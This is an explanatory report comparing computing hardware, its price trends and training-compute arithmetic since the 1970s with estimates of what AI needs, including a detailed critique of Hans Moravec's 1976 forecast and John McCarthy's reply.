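# Computing hardware and data since the 1970s, compared with what AI needs

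## What is measured when hardware is compared with the needs of AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to make computers do things that take intelligence when people do them. Researchers began serious work on it in the 1950s, and for decades their programs fell far short of their hopes. Since the 1970s, some of them have tried to explain the delay, and predict its end, by comparing the computers they had with the computer they thought an intelligent machine would need. Some based this requirement on the human brain, while more recent forecasters have based it on the amount of arithmetic needed to train a neural network, a program whose behavior comes from millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Forecasters using either method estimate how far existing computers fall short, then use the trend in computer prices to predict when the shortfall will end.

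The usefulness of such a date depends on why machine intelligence took so long. Computers may have been too weak, the text and images a machine could have learned from may have been on paper and film where programs couldn't use them, or nobody may have known the right method, in which case faster computers would not have helped. Researchers have disagreed about this. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, estimated that the computers of the day were a million times less powerful than the brain, while John McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, thought the machines of thirty years earlier were "fast enough if only we knew how to program them".

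MIT FutureTech's 2026 essay *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* lists four inputs to AI (ideas, data, efficient hardware and money) and argues that hardware held back the rest. Claude Shannon had described the statistical prediction of text in 1948, and Frank Rosenblatt had invented the perceptron, the ancestor of today's artificial neurons, by 1957. Some of the essay's best evidence predates the recent boom. Looking back in 1990 on thirty years of neural networks, Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr wrote that slow computers kept the networks small. The claim that hardware held back data is also solid, since nobody could have collected a web's worth of text before the web existed. The claim that it held back ideas is weaker. The essay acknowledges that some key algorithms were missing and argues that researchers with more computing power would have found them sooner,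 which is plausible but counterfactual.

### Four supplies and their units

Hardware can be too weak for AI in several ways. One is processing speed, the number of steps a computer carries out each second. Until the 1990s people usually measured it in MIPS, millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is a step such as adding two numbers, fetching one from memory or jumping to another part of the program. The usual unit in AI is now FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on numbers with a fractional part (FLOPs) that a machine does each second. Conversion between the two units is imprecise. On an old computer one instruction gives at most one FLOP, and often none, because much of a program consists of moving and testing data.

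Working memory holds data the processor can access immediately, while long-term storage, on disk or tape, holds much more but is slower to access. Both are measured in bits, in bytes of eight bits, or, on older machines, in "words" of a fixed number of bits. Digital data takes up storage but is a separate resource, because a laboratory can have enough disk space for a library's worth of text without having the text. Researchers measure a corpus, a collection of machine-readable text or speech, in words or in tokens, the units a language model reads, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word.

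### Speed, training compute and the cost of running a model

FLOP/s is a rate and FLOP is a total, like kilometers per hour and kilometers, but people often confuse them. *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a note by the law firm WilmerHale, defines training compute as a cumulative number of operations "per second", which mixes a total with a rate. The Commission itself uses a total, counting a model as general-purpose if, among other things, its training took more than 10^23 floating point operations. The petaflop/s-day, a popular unit, can add to the confusion because its name includes a rate. It is the total work done in a day by a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s, or about 10^20 FLOP.

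The total for a training run, its training compute, follows from the size of the model and the amount of text. The research group Epoch AI sets out the reasoning in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. Each parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token, which makes 2 FLOP. Training then adds a backward pass, in which the computer works out how each parameter should change. This costs about twice as much as the forward pass, because at every layer the computer must trace the error back both to the layer's parameters and to its inputs. Two and four make six:

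training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The rule is still in use. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applies it to models in the Qwen3 family and extends it to reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained on its own answers to problems. Before the training step, the model writes the answers and a reference copy evaluates them, each using one forward pass. This brings the total compute to about 10 FLOP per parameter for each token written.

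Running a trained model takes only the forward pass. In a 2026 analysis, Epoch AI counts 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, plus an amount that grows with the length of the earlier text the model uses. Active parameters are those used for a given token, which in some models are only part of the total.

A small example shows how the three quantities fit together. Training a model with one million parameters on 20 million tokens takes 6 × 10^6 × 2 × 10^7, or 1.2 × 10^14 FLOP. A computer with a peak speed of 10^9 FLOP/s that achieves 40 percent of its peak finishes in about three and a half days. Running the model takes 2 million FLOP per token, so the same computer produces 200 tokens a second. A computer a thousand times slower would still produce a token every five seconds, which a patient user could tolerate, but it would need nine and a half years for the training run. Whether a computer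 could support an AI therefore depends on whether it has to train the model or only run it, and the dates when hardware became fast enough for each can differ by decades.

Chips run below their peak speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data, from memory or from one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts typical utilization, the share of peak speed achieved, at 30 to 50 percent in large training runs. OpenAI's image model ImageGPT took the equivalent of 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip. With a peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s and 30 percent utilization, the calculation is 2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.3, or 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The peak speed depends on the numerical precision used, which Epoch AI had to guess. Even the estimates that Epoch AI labels "confident" have a margin of error of a factor of three in either direction, and the "speculative"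 ones a factor of about thirty. Comparisons of this kind are seldom accurate to better than a factor of ten.

A company can use about as much compute running its models as training them. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* starts from a statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Models of that period were trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens, and training on a token takes three times as much compute as generating one. Training such a model therefore took about as much compute as generating 30 trillion tokens, which is close to the yearly output. Epoch AI calls this analysis naive, and it is, but it shows that neither training nor running has to use far more compute than the other.

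### From a shortfall to a date

If the available computing power grows by the same factor every year, it reaches the required level when available × growth^years = needed. Taking logarithms gives the wait:

years to wait = log(needed / available) / log(yearly growth factor)

In 1976, for example, Moravec estimated that hardware fell short of what AI needs by a factor of a million. He also found that the price of an electronic function had fallen tenfold every five years, so a dollar bought about 1.58 times as much each year. At that rate, closing the gap would take 30 years (log 1,000,000 / log 1.58 = 6 / 0.2), until 2006.

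Moravec himself expected to wait about ten years. He thought that prices would fall a hundredfold in the next five years, as microprocessors found a mass market, and tenfold in the five after that, which makes a factor of a thousand. The other factor of a thousand came from spending, since he reckoned that a million dollars would already buy a thousand small machines at $1,000 each. With the same million dollars but the steady rate of price decline, the wait is 15 years. The date can therefore be 1986, 1991 or 2006 without any change to the estimate of the brain.

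If the estimate of the brain's computing power is wrong by a factor of 100, the forecast date moves by ten years at Moravec's steady growth rate, whether the original shortfall was a factor of a thousand or a billion. The wait grows only with the logarithm of the shortfall, which is the main reason anyone attempts such forecasts when the requirements are so poorly known. An error in the growth rate, however, lengthens or shortens the entire wait. The table gives the wait in years for three growth rates, two of them from Epoch AI's breakdown of the growth in training compute.

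| Yearly growth factor | Shortfall of 10^4 | Shortfall of 10^6 | Shortfall of 10^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.41 (speed of the hardware used for training, Epoch AI) | 27 | 40 | 54 |
| 1.58 (computing per dollar, Moravec) | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| 4.2 (compute of whole training runs, Epoch AI) | 6 | 10 | 13 |

A millionfold shortfall in computing power would take forty years to close at the rate hardware improves, but ten at the rate training compute grows. The two measured rates differ because developers also used 1.69 times as many chips each year and ran them 1.53 times as long. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth since 2010 to increased spending. Spending cannot keep growing this fast for long. MIT FutureTech calculates that, on the current trend, a single frontier model would cost more than the output of the world economy by 2040. Extrapolating the 4.2-fold annual growth in training compute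 beyond the 2030s assumes impossible spending. Forecasts based on training compute, such as the 2020 biological anchors forecast, therefore have to treat spending and hardware separately.

Better methods can also shrink the requirement by reaching the same result with less computation. If they halved the requirement every year, the growth factor in the formula would double, and Moravec's 30 years would become 12.

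### Necessary and sufficient hardware

The formula gives the date when computers reach a certain size, which may not be when an intelligent machine appears. An amount of hardware is necessary for a capability if no program could produce it on less, and sufficient if some program could produce it on that amount. Even with sufficient hardware, somebody has to find the program and, if the program learns, the data to train it on.

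Almost every requirement used in such comparisons is an amount that would suffice for one particular method. The brain shows at most that its computing power is enough when used the way the brain uses it, and a modern training run shows the same for modern training. MIT FutureTech put a current frontier model at about 10^26 FLOP and the ENIAC, the American army's computer of 1946, at about 500 FLOP/s, so one ENIAC would have needed some six million billion years to train the model. Nobody could have trained it in 1946, but some other method might need far less computation. McCarthy held that if a program needs a great deal of computation to match people, its designers do not understand how to do the task efficiently. He may have been right about that but wrong about the dates, since understanding might take longer to arrive than hardware.

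When the hardware arrives first, the result is called a hardware overhang, though the term has no settled meaning. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses it for a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when someone develops the software, so many others soon follow the first such system. If the software comes first, while the hardware is still expensive, powerful systems stay rare for a while. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* attributes the overhang to a new algorithm that uses existing computers far more efficiently. *Taboo “compute overhang”* reports several meanings that its author's friends gave for the phrase, the most common being that sufficient hardware for human-level AI already exists. It dismisses that notion as useless and prefers to ask how quickly developers could scale up the largest training runs.

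That preference makes sense for planning, but this report uses the common reading because the historical dispute is about that one. A hardware overhang here means that existing computers could already support a capability that nobody yet knows how to program. McCarthy was in effect claiming that there had been an overhang since the 1970s. Such a claim is hard to test, because only a program that performs the task on the old machine would prove it conclusively.

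Training a model creates a hardware overhang in AI Impacts' sense, because whoever has enough hardware to train the model also has enough to run many copies of it. Training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token and running takes 2, so the chips that trained a model on 10 trillion tokens can then process roughly 30 trillion in the time that training took.

### The PDP-10

Early comparisons usually set AI's needs against a PDP-10, a mainframe from the Digital Equipment Corporation and the standard machine of American AI laboratories in the 1970s. Its designers describe its history in *The Evolution of the DECsystem 10* (Bell, Kotok and colleagues, 1978). McCarthy and Marvin Minsky were among the users who advised on its predecessor, the PDP-6, and the designers wanted the machine to run Lisp, the favorite programming language of AI researchers, efficiently. Members of the Stanford AI laboratory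 also did much of the groundwork for a later model, the KL10. The first model, the KA10, shipped in September 1967. The processor cost $150,000, and a full system, according to Computer History Wiki's *KA10*, cost between $300,000 and $700,000.

Moravec's figure for the KA10, roughly one instruction per microsecond, or 1 MIPS, was generous. Bell and colleagues give an average of 0.38 MIPS, and Computer History Wiki gives about three microseconds per instruction. The difference matters little against a millionfold shortfall, since it amounts to two years of improvement at his steady rate. The later models lie on either side of his figure, with the KI10 of 1972 at 0.72 MIPS and the KL10 of 1975 at 1.8. The machine served many people at once, and Moravec estimated that each got a tenth of its power. Writing in a high-level language instead of hand-tuned machine code reduced speed by another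 factor of ten, and an interpreter, which translates a program as it runs, could bring the loss to a factor of a thousand.

Memory came in words of 36 bits. An instruction had room for an 18-bit address, which could distinguish 2^18, or 262,144, words, and a PDP-10 in the Computer History Museum's collection is labelled with that memory size. This is 9.4 million bits, or about 1.2 megabytes, which was a lot for the time. Computer History Wiki's *ITS machine configurations* reports that the PDP-6 at MIT's AI laboratory began with a sixteenth of that amount, and that the full-sized memory that arrived in the summer of 1966 took another year to work properly. Data was also stored on disks and on reels of magnetic tape, which held some 450,000 characters each. The disks on Moravec's machine delivered 6.4 million bits a second, so they could refill the memory in about a second and a half.

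The one-million-parameter model from the earlier example would have needed the memory of nearly four such machines, at one word per parameter. Training it on one KA10 with no other users would have taken ten years, even if every instruction had counted as a FLOP.

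## The price of processing speed from the 1970s to 2026

A forecast of this kind depends heavily on how fast computing gets cheaper. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, by the economist Nordhaus (2007), provides the longest record of this, with prices and speeds for 253 devices, from a clerk with a pencil to the desktop computers of 2006. Nordhaus measured speed relative to a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in eighty. No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern PC, so he linked several: addition time for the earliest devices, then formulas combining arithmetic speed with memory and word length (one of them Moravec's), then instruction counts, and finally standard sets of test programs. He calculated price by spreading the purchase cost over a machine's working life, adding operating costs and correcting for inflation.

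Small errors at each link in the index could have added up over a range of trillions. To check, a colleague had a Dell desktop do 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. It was 470 billion times as fast as a person, close to the index's estimate of 410 billion.

On this measure, the price of a computation fell by a factor of seven trillion between 1850 and 2006. Very little of the fall came before the Second World War, when the best machines were ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. The price began to fall much faster in about 1944.

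The roboticist Moravec's version of the same curve is steeper at the end. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) plotted the MIPS that $1,000 would buy for 150 computers built between 1900 and 1997. Computing per dollar rose a millionfold from 1940 to 1980, doubling every two years. By his account, the doubling time fell to 18 months in the 1980s and to 12 months by the late 1990s. He called this faster than exponential growth and thought the curve hinted that doubling times would shrink further. A millionfold gain takes forty years if computing per dollar doubles every two years, but twenty if it doubles every year.

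### What made computing cheaper

For decades, the price of processing speed fell mainly because transistors shrank. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a given area of chip had doubled every year. Later versions of Moore's law put the doubling time at 18 months or two years. Nordhaus points out that prices were already falling fast before Moore wrote. In his data, the steep fall began in the mid-1940s, when computers still ran on vacuum tubes.

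Smaller transistors were also faster, following a pattern that engineers call Dennard scaling. If every dimension of a transistor halves, four fit where one did. If the voltage halves too, each can switch twice as often on a quarter of the power. The same area of chip then does eight times the work without getting hotter. Designers used this to raise the clock speed, the number of steps, or cycles, a processor takes each second. The median machine in Nordhaus's data ran at 5.6 million cycles a second in the 1970s and 1.8 billion in 2000–2006.

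Dennard scaling ended around 2004, when engineers could no longer lower the voltage without current leaking through transistors that were supposed to be off. Clock speeds stalled, and manufacturers began putting several processors, or cores, on each chip. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) extended Nordhaus's work to 2022 using benchmark scores for ordinary processors. Scores for finishing a single task improved more slowly after 2005, but scores for the number of tasks finished in a given time kept their old pace until about 2015, because extra cores help only when there is work to divide among them. According to Soft Machines' *Economics after Moore's Law*, the cost per transistor also began falling more slowly after 2011, when chipmakers started standing transistors on their sides to fit more in.

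Neural networks suit parallel chips well. Most of their computation is multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers, and most of those multiplications don't depend on one another. A graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip designed for drawing video-game images, has thousands of simple arithmetic units that can do them side by side. Researchers began adopting GPUs for machine learning around 2010. Chip designers then added circuits that multiply whole blocks of a matrix at once. NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, calls these circuits tensor cores.

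Chip designers also gained speed by using shorter numbers. Scientific programs commonly store a number in 32 or 64 bits, but neural networks can work with a lot of rounding, and a 16-bit number needs half the memory of a 32-bit one and a much smaller multiplying circuit. Epoch AI finds that GPUs run on average about 11 times as fast with tensor cores and 16-bit numbers as with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and about 13 times as fast with 8-bit integers. It credits these features with about half of the improvement in chip performance since they appeared. NVIDIA's more recent Blackwell chips also handle 6-bit and even 4-bit numbers.

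### What Epoch AI found

Until about 2022, estimates of how long GPUs took to improve tenfold in speed per dollar ranged from five to fifteen years. Epoch AI merged two existing datasets, removed duplicates, and kept the 470 GPU models released from 2006 to 2021. It then fitted an exponential trend to their peak 32-bit speed per dollar, which doubled every 2.46 years (95 percent interval 2.24 to 2.72). The doubling time was 2.95 years (2.54 to 3.52) for the best-value GPU of each month, and 2.07 years (1.54 to 3.13) for the 26 models that researchers had used to train well-known AI systems. The last interval is wide because the sample is small. Epoch AI suspected that part of this faster rate came from laboratories buying better GPUs over time, and settled on a doubling time of about two and a half years. "Huang's law", a claim by NVIDIA's chief executive that GPUs improve 25-fold every five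 years, would mean a doubling time of 1.08 years, much shorter than any of these estimates.

That study counts every model once, however many were sold. In 2026 Epoch AI took sales into account. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, it divided the total performance of all AI chips sold, across 24 types, by the total spent on them in constant dollars. It defined performance as peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long scores the same. Performance per dollar rose 49 percent a year (90 percent interval, 36 to 66 percent), which means it doubled every 1.7 years.

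Performance per dollar grew unevenly over those three years. It rose only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. Twelve quarters with one big jump are thin evidence for a trend, and the interval reflects scatter around the fitted line, which is little help in predicting when the next jump will come. However, a longer comparison gives the same rate. NVIDIA's GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and has roughly 200 times the performance, so its performance per dollar is about 37 times as high. Over nine years, that is also 49 percent a year.

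### How the ratings flatter the chips

In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the gain in speed per dollar since 2016 shrinks from a factor of 37 to perhaps 1.3 to 1.6. Epoch AI lists versions of the P100 at 9.3 to 11 trillion such operations a second and the GB300's processor at 80 trillion, which is seven to nine times the speed for 5.5 times the price. Nearly all of the gain in those nine years went to programs that can use matrix circuits and short numbers. Neural networks can use both, but a weather model that needs full precision gains far less, as would an AI program of the 1970s.

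Even developers of neural networks don't benefit from a new number format immediately. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) traced the formats that developers reported using in training and found that new ones took three to four years to become widespread. It may therefore be years before most training runs use a chip's shortest format and get the speed it offers. Chip designers also sometimes reduce speed in one format to increase it in another. The GB300's processor does 8-bit integer arithmetic at less than a tenth of the rate of the H100, NVIDIA's leading chip of 2022.

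Peak ratings are also theoretical. The H100 is rated at 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, but SemiAnalysis notes that it hits its power limit before reaching that speed. Because of this limit and the time chips spend waiting for data, large training runs achieve the 30 to 50 percent of peak already described.

The 2026 analysis counts only the cost of the card or module, although nobody can train a large model on a bare card. An earlier measure from Epoch AI assigned each GPU an eighth of the cost of an eight-GPU server, and *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) reported growth of about 30 percent a year. Differences in the period and the chips probably account for some of the gap between 30 and 49 percent. Google and Amazon are harder to compare because they design their own chips and pay only the cost of procuring them. Google's TPU v6e appears to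 give 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, partly because its price leaves out the large profit that NVIDIA adds. Neither the card price nor the server share includes electricity and cooling, which Our World in Data says are also missing from its own chart, *GPU computational performance per dollar*.

### From a PDP-10 to an AI chip of 2025

Subject to these cautions, the table compares the PDP-10 with the chips of 2025. The prices given earlier, $150,000 for the processor and up to $700,000 for a full system, are for the KA10 of 1967. The comparison therefore covers 58 years, during which American consumer prices rose about 9.6-fold. For the PDP-10's speed, the table uses both Moravec's figure of 1 MIPS and the designers' figure of 0.38 MIPS.

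An H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025. It is rated at 67 trillion operations a second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and 990 trillion in 16-bit arithmetic on its tensor cores. The GB300 gives 2.33 times as much performance per dollar as the H100 on Epoch AI's bit-weighted measure.

| Assumptions | PDP-10, instructions per second per dollar | AI chip, operations per second per dollar | Gain after inflation |
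|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious: 1 MIPS, processor only; H100 in 32-bit | 6.7 | 2.6 billion | 4 billion |
| Middle: 0.38 MIPS, processor only; H100 in 16-bit | 2.5 | 38 billion | 140 billion |
| Generous: 0.38 MIPS, full system; GB300 in 16-bit equivalents | 0.54 | 89 billion | 1.6 trillion |

The generous case overstates the gain because it compares a whole computer with a bare card. Even so, the two cases imply fairly similar doubling times. A 4-billion-fold gain over 58 years is a doubling every 22 months, and a 1.6-trillion-fold gain is a doubling every 17. The steady rate Moravec gave in 1976, tenfold in five years, is a doubling every 18 months, and it has held up well as a long-run average.

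The two columns of speeds count different things. A PDP-10 instruction could be any step of any program, and each could depend on the result of the one before. A 16-bit operation on a tensor core is one multiplication or addition inside a matrix product, and the chip reaches its rated speed only when a program supplies huge numbers of them together. A Lisp program that searches through symbols and branches at every step could hardly use those circuits, so the table overstates the gain for that kind of AI, probably by a lot.

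For neural networks the bias is in the opposite direction, because a PDP-10 would have needed several instructions for each FLOP. Nordhaus's rough conversion factors imply about three instructions per FLOP (he counts a FLOP as 475 of his units and an instruction on the VAX, the minicomputer that defines 1 MIPS, as 150). Using that ratio would triple every figure in the last column.

### Has the pace always accelerated?

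Moravec's claim of a shrinking doubling time is easy to test once the studies are in the same units. Nordhaus reports logarithmic rates, and so do Coyle and Hampton, but to a different base. Readers can mistake these rates for ordinary percentages. For example, Coyle and Hampton's 19.5 percent a year for 2000–2005 means that a dollar bought 57 percent more speed each year. The table converts all the rates to ordinary percentage growth in speed per dollar, after inflation.

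| Period | What the study measured | Growth per year | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–55 | Computers, Nordhaus | 57% | 1.5 |
| 1955–65 | Same | 53% | 1.6 |
| 1965–75 | Same | 44% | 1.9 |
| 1975–85 | Same | 24% | 3.2 |
| 1985–95 | Same | 110% | 0.9 |
| 1995–2006 | Same | 84% | 1.1 |
| 2000–05 | Ordinary processors, Coyle and Hampton | 57% | 1.5 |
| 2005–15 | Same | 23% | 3.4 |
| 2015–22 | Same | 3% | 21 |
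| 2006–21 | GPUs, Epoch AI | 33% | 2.5 |
| 2023–25 | AI chips weighted by sales, Epoch AI | 49% | 1.7 |

Moravec described his own decade accurately, as Nordhaus also finds a doubling time of about a year from 1985 on. This acceleration is one of the firmest results in Nordhaus's statistics. Moravec's examples show it too, with the price of 1 MIPS falling from $100,000 in the early 1980s to $1,000 in 1990.

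In the forty years before 1985, Nordhaus's doubling times get longer each decade, from 1.5 years to 3.2. This slowdown isn't visible in their average of 1.9 years, which agrees with Moravec's two. It is also uncertain how real the slowdown was, because the part after 1975 is only borderline statistically significant and Nordhaus could not explain it.

After 1998 the claim is false. For ordinary processors, the growth rate fell by more than half after 2005 and fell again after 2015. Coyle and Hampton's summary dates the slowdown only to the mid-2010s, which is hard to reconcile with their figures. The 21-year doubling time at the end is shaky because it averages four benchmarks, one of which shows computing becoming more expensive, perhaps because demand for such processors rose and chips were scarce after 2020. Without that benchmark, the doubling time would be about eight years, still much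 slower than in the 1990s.

GPUs did better but did not return to the old pace. When Coyle and Hampton split Epoch AI's GPU data at 2015, they found growth in 32-bit arithmetic of 39 percent a year before that date and 21 percent after it. The 49 percent since 2023 may not mark a recovery, because it includes the matrix circuits and short formats that the 32-bit figures leave out, so the two are not strictly comparable. Over the 15 years of the GPU study, the measured trend gives a gain of about 70 times, compared with the 33,000 times that Moravec's yearly doubling would have produced.

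### The largest data centers

The computing power of the largest AI data center has grown much faster than the computing power a dollar buys, because companies have spent far more. Epoch AI measures a data center in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same computing power. In August 2024 the record was 80,000, at a Google site in Nebraska. By Epoch AI's count, the record has since doubled every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. The world's total stock of AI computing has grown at about the same rate since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Because price-performance has risen 1.49-fold a year, spending on the largest site must have more than doubled annually.

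The largest known site in November 2026 was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* put its capacity at 1.5 million H100-equivalents on November 5, and Epoch AI's more precise figure is 1,475,000. The site's computing hardware can draw 1,246 megawatts. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, came second with 1,019,000 H100-equivalents.

These are outside estimates based on satellite images, permits and company statements, and they change. On November 6, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still listed Colossus 2 at only 946 megawatts, behind an Amazon site in Indiana that Anthropic uses. Epoch AI estimates that four out of five of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

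Colossus 2 has a peak speed of about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s, based on the H100's 16-bit rating. At 40 percent of that speed, it would finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP, MIT FutureTech's figure for a frontier model, in two days. Meta's Hyperion, which Epoch AI expects to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, would need less than one day. These estimates assume that one developer uses the whole site for a single run. A company may divide a site among many jobs and customers, in which case the run would take longer.

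## The 1976 dispute between Hans Moravec and John McCarthy

In the spring of 1976 Moravec was a graduate student at Stanford's AI laboratory, trying to make a computer steer a vehicle around obstacles using a television camera. The program needed several minutes of computing for each picture. In May he wrote *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, which attributes the slow progress of AI to a shortage of computing power and forecasts when the shortage will end. McCarthy, his advisor, doubted the conclusions and wrote a page of comments the same month.

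McCarthy had leaned toward the opposite view for two decades. The roboticist Rodney Brooks quotes the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer workshop, which gave the field its name. In it, McCarthy and his co-authors granted that computers might be too slow and too small to imitate many higher functions of the brain, but they thought the bigger obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have".

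### The argument from flight

Moravec began by arguing that intelligence had evolved several times. Octopuses and people both descend from something like a hydra, a small animal with a primitive net of nerves, yet an octopus in a Cousteau film worked out how to pull the cork from a bowl and eat the lobster inside. Birds do some of their cleverest learning with brain regions that mammals lack. Since evolution had produced intelligence without planning it, Moravec concluded that engineers should be able to build it "in short order".

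Moravec argued that AI lacked computing power, and he compared it with flight. Birds had shown that flying was possible, but inventors struggled badly without an engine strong enough for the weight. With enough power, he wrote, even a shingle will fly, and designers can best refine the aerodynamics once they have a crude airplane to experiment with.

The history of flight supports Moravec's argument less than he thought. He used Samuel Langley's steam-powered aircraft as his example of too little power, but Langley's unmanned steam models flew successfully in 1896. Langley's manned aircraft of 1903 had a gasoline engine of about 50 horsepower and crashed into the Potomac River twice. Nine days after the second crash, the Wright brothers flew with 12 horsepower and a better design, having worked out how to control an aircraft in the air.

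Moravec also wrote that "there are known brute force solutions to most AI problems" and that only weak machines made them impractical, but he did not list any of these solutions. Chess has one in the strict sense: examining every line of play to the end. But there are more than 10^40 legal positions, and a computer checking a trillion a second would need over 10^20 years. A millionfold increase in power would still leave this impractical. For conversation or common sense, nobody in 1976 could have said what a program should search through or how it would recognize a right answer.

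Moravec had a better argument, which holds even if nobody knows a solution yet. With faster machines, researchers could try out rival schemes and let the results guide them. He illustrated this with his own work in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1976), a version for general readers that he revised in 1978. He could often judge a change to his program only after it had processed tens of pictures, which took hours. Many promising ideas would have slowed the program by another factor of 10 or 100, so he could not reasonably spend the days or weeks needed to test them.

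Moravec thought his colleagues had stopped discussing the shortage for bad reasons. Early researchers had worried openly that their machines were too small, but he wrote that later ones feared saying so would make AI look impractical and lose them funding. He also accused many of the field's most influential people of snobbery, saying they wanted to discover the laws of intelligence as physicists discover laws of nature, and looked down on engineering. McCarthy, who wanted to express common-sense knowledge in mathematical logic, fits the description, though Moravec did not name him there.

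### What the eye computes

Moravec estimated the missing power in two ways, from the human visual system and from the number of neurons in the brain. For vision, his unit of work was the "simple operator", a basic step applied to a whole picture. One example is high-pass filtering, which brings out edges by subtracting from each pixel the average of its neighborhood. He made three estimates about the eye and brain:

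- The optic nerve has a million fibers, so an image is about a million pixels.
- The eye processes ten images a second.
- The visual cortex is a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that applies one simple operator, so it applies a thousand operators to each image.

Multiplying these gives 10,000 million-pixel operators a second. A PDP-10 running tight machine code, with no other users, took at least 10 seconds to filter a picture of 256 × 256 pixels, which is a sixteenth of a million. It would therefore take 160 seconds for a million pixels, and the gap is:

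10,000 operators per second × 160 seconds per operator = 1.6 million

A computer does not need to apply every operator to every part of every picture. Moravec allowed "an order of magnitude" for this and reduced the requirement from 1.6 million PDP-10s to 100,000, which is a factor of 16 rather than ten.

The arithmetic is otherwise sound, but the figure of a thousand operators depends on Moravec's assumption that the cortex computes as intensively as the retina through its whole depth, which he stated openly but gave little evidence for. The computer's side of the comparison is also doubtful. Ten seconds for 65,536 pixels is about 150 microseconds per pixel, enough for 150 instructions at Moravec's figure of 1 MIPS, or about 60 at the designers' figure of 0.38 MIPS. A program that keeps running totals can compute a plain local average in perhaps twenty instructions per pixel, whatever the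 size of the neighborhood, so better code might have closed part of the gap.

### What the neurons compute

For the whole brain, Moravec wanted a measure that would apply to any device, so he took one from information theory. If a machine can move to any of N equally likely next states in time t, its "compute power" is log2(N) / t, in bits per second. A device whose next state is completely predictable has a compute power of zero.

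Moravec roughly estimated that a KA10 could carry out one of 2^5 instructions each microsecond, using one of 2^4 registers and one of 2^18 memory locations. That makes 2^27 possibilities, or 27 bits, per microsecond, which is 27 million bits per second. He then reduced the figure because many sequences of instructions lead to the same result. He assumed that the order of a second's million instructions never matters, and divided the number of outcomes by 1,000,000!, the number of ways to order them. This subtracts the base-2 logarithm of 1,000,000!, about 18.5 million, and leaves 8.5 million bits per second. A disk feeding data into memory adds less than another million, so he put the total at 10 million at most.

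For the brain he assumed that:

- the processing happens in the neurons and their connections, not in some more compact chemical code;
- evolution uses the neurons reasonably efficiently;
- each neuron is either firing or not firing, and can change about once a millisecond;
- there are 40 billion of them.

The brain can then reach 2^(40 billion) states in a millisecond, which gives 40 trillion bits per second. Moravec described this as about a million times the maximum power of the KA10. By his own figures, it is 4 million times the KA10's rounded 10 million bits per second, or 4.7 million times the 8.5 million. Only the uncorrected 27 million gives a ratio close to one million. His neuron count is also inconsistent, because elsewhere in the essay he associates near-human intelligence with a hundred billion neurons, which would raise the ratio to ten million. At his steady rate of price decline,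 either correction delays the date by only three to five years.

More importantly, Moravec measured the brain and the computer differently. He counted every neuron as a separate switch, but he counted the computer by its instructions, each of which uses many switches. He also corrected the computer's figure for redundancy but left the brain's at its theoretical maximum. Moravec himself recognized the main difficulty. He noted that a processor with 100,000 components, each able to change state in 100 nanoseconds, could potentially process a trillion bits per second if it were rewired for a task. His figure for the brain is only 40 times higher. A factor of 100,000 in the four-millionfold gap therefore comes from running programs on a general-purpose machine instead of building a circuit for the task.

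He even thought that a million logic gates of a known type, with a trillion bits of slower storage, could probably behave like a human nervous system if connected the right way. But nobody could design such a system within the next few years. He expected to reach the goal sooner by writing ordinary programs and accepting that they would waste computing power, which is why he wanted a million PDP-10s.

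One of the two calculations gives a factor of a million. The other covers only vision and gives 100,000, so the popular version is a little generous in presenting them as separate derivations of the same factor. The two results are compatible, since together they imply that vision takes up a tenth of the brain's power.

### How the date came out at 1986

Moravec's price chart runs from 1950 to the pocket calculators of 1976. These are the transistor prices marked on it, with the rate of each fall.

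| Year | Product | Price per transistor | Years per tenfold fall since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | Single transistor | $100 | |
| 1957 | Single transistor | $10 | 6.0 |
| 1960 | Single transistor | $1 | 3.0 |
| 1965 | Integrated circuit | $0.08 | 4.6 |
| 1976 | Pocket calculator costing $5 | $0.0005 | 5.0 |

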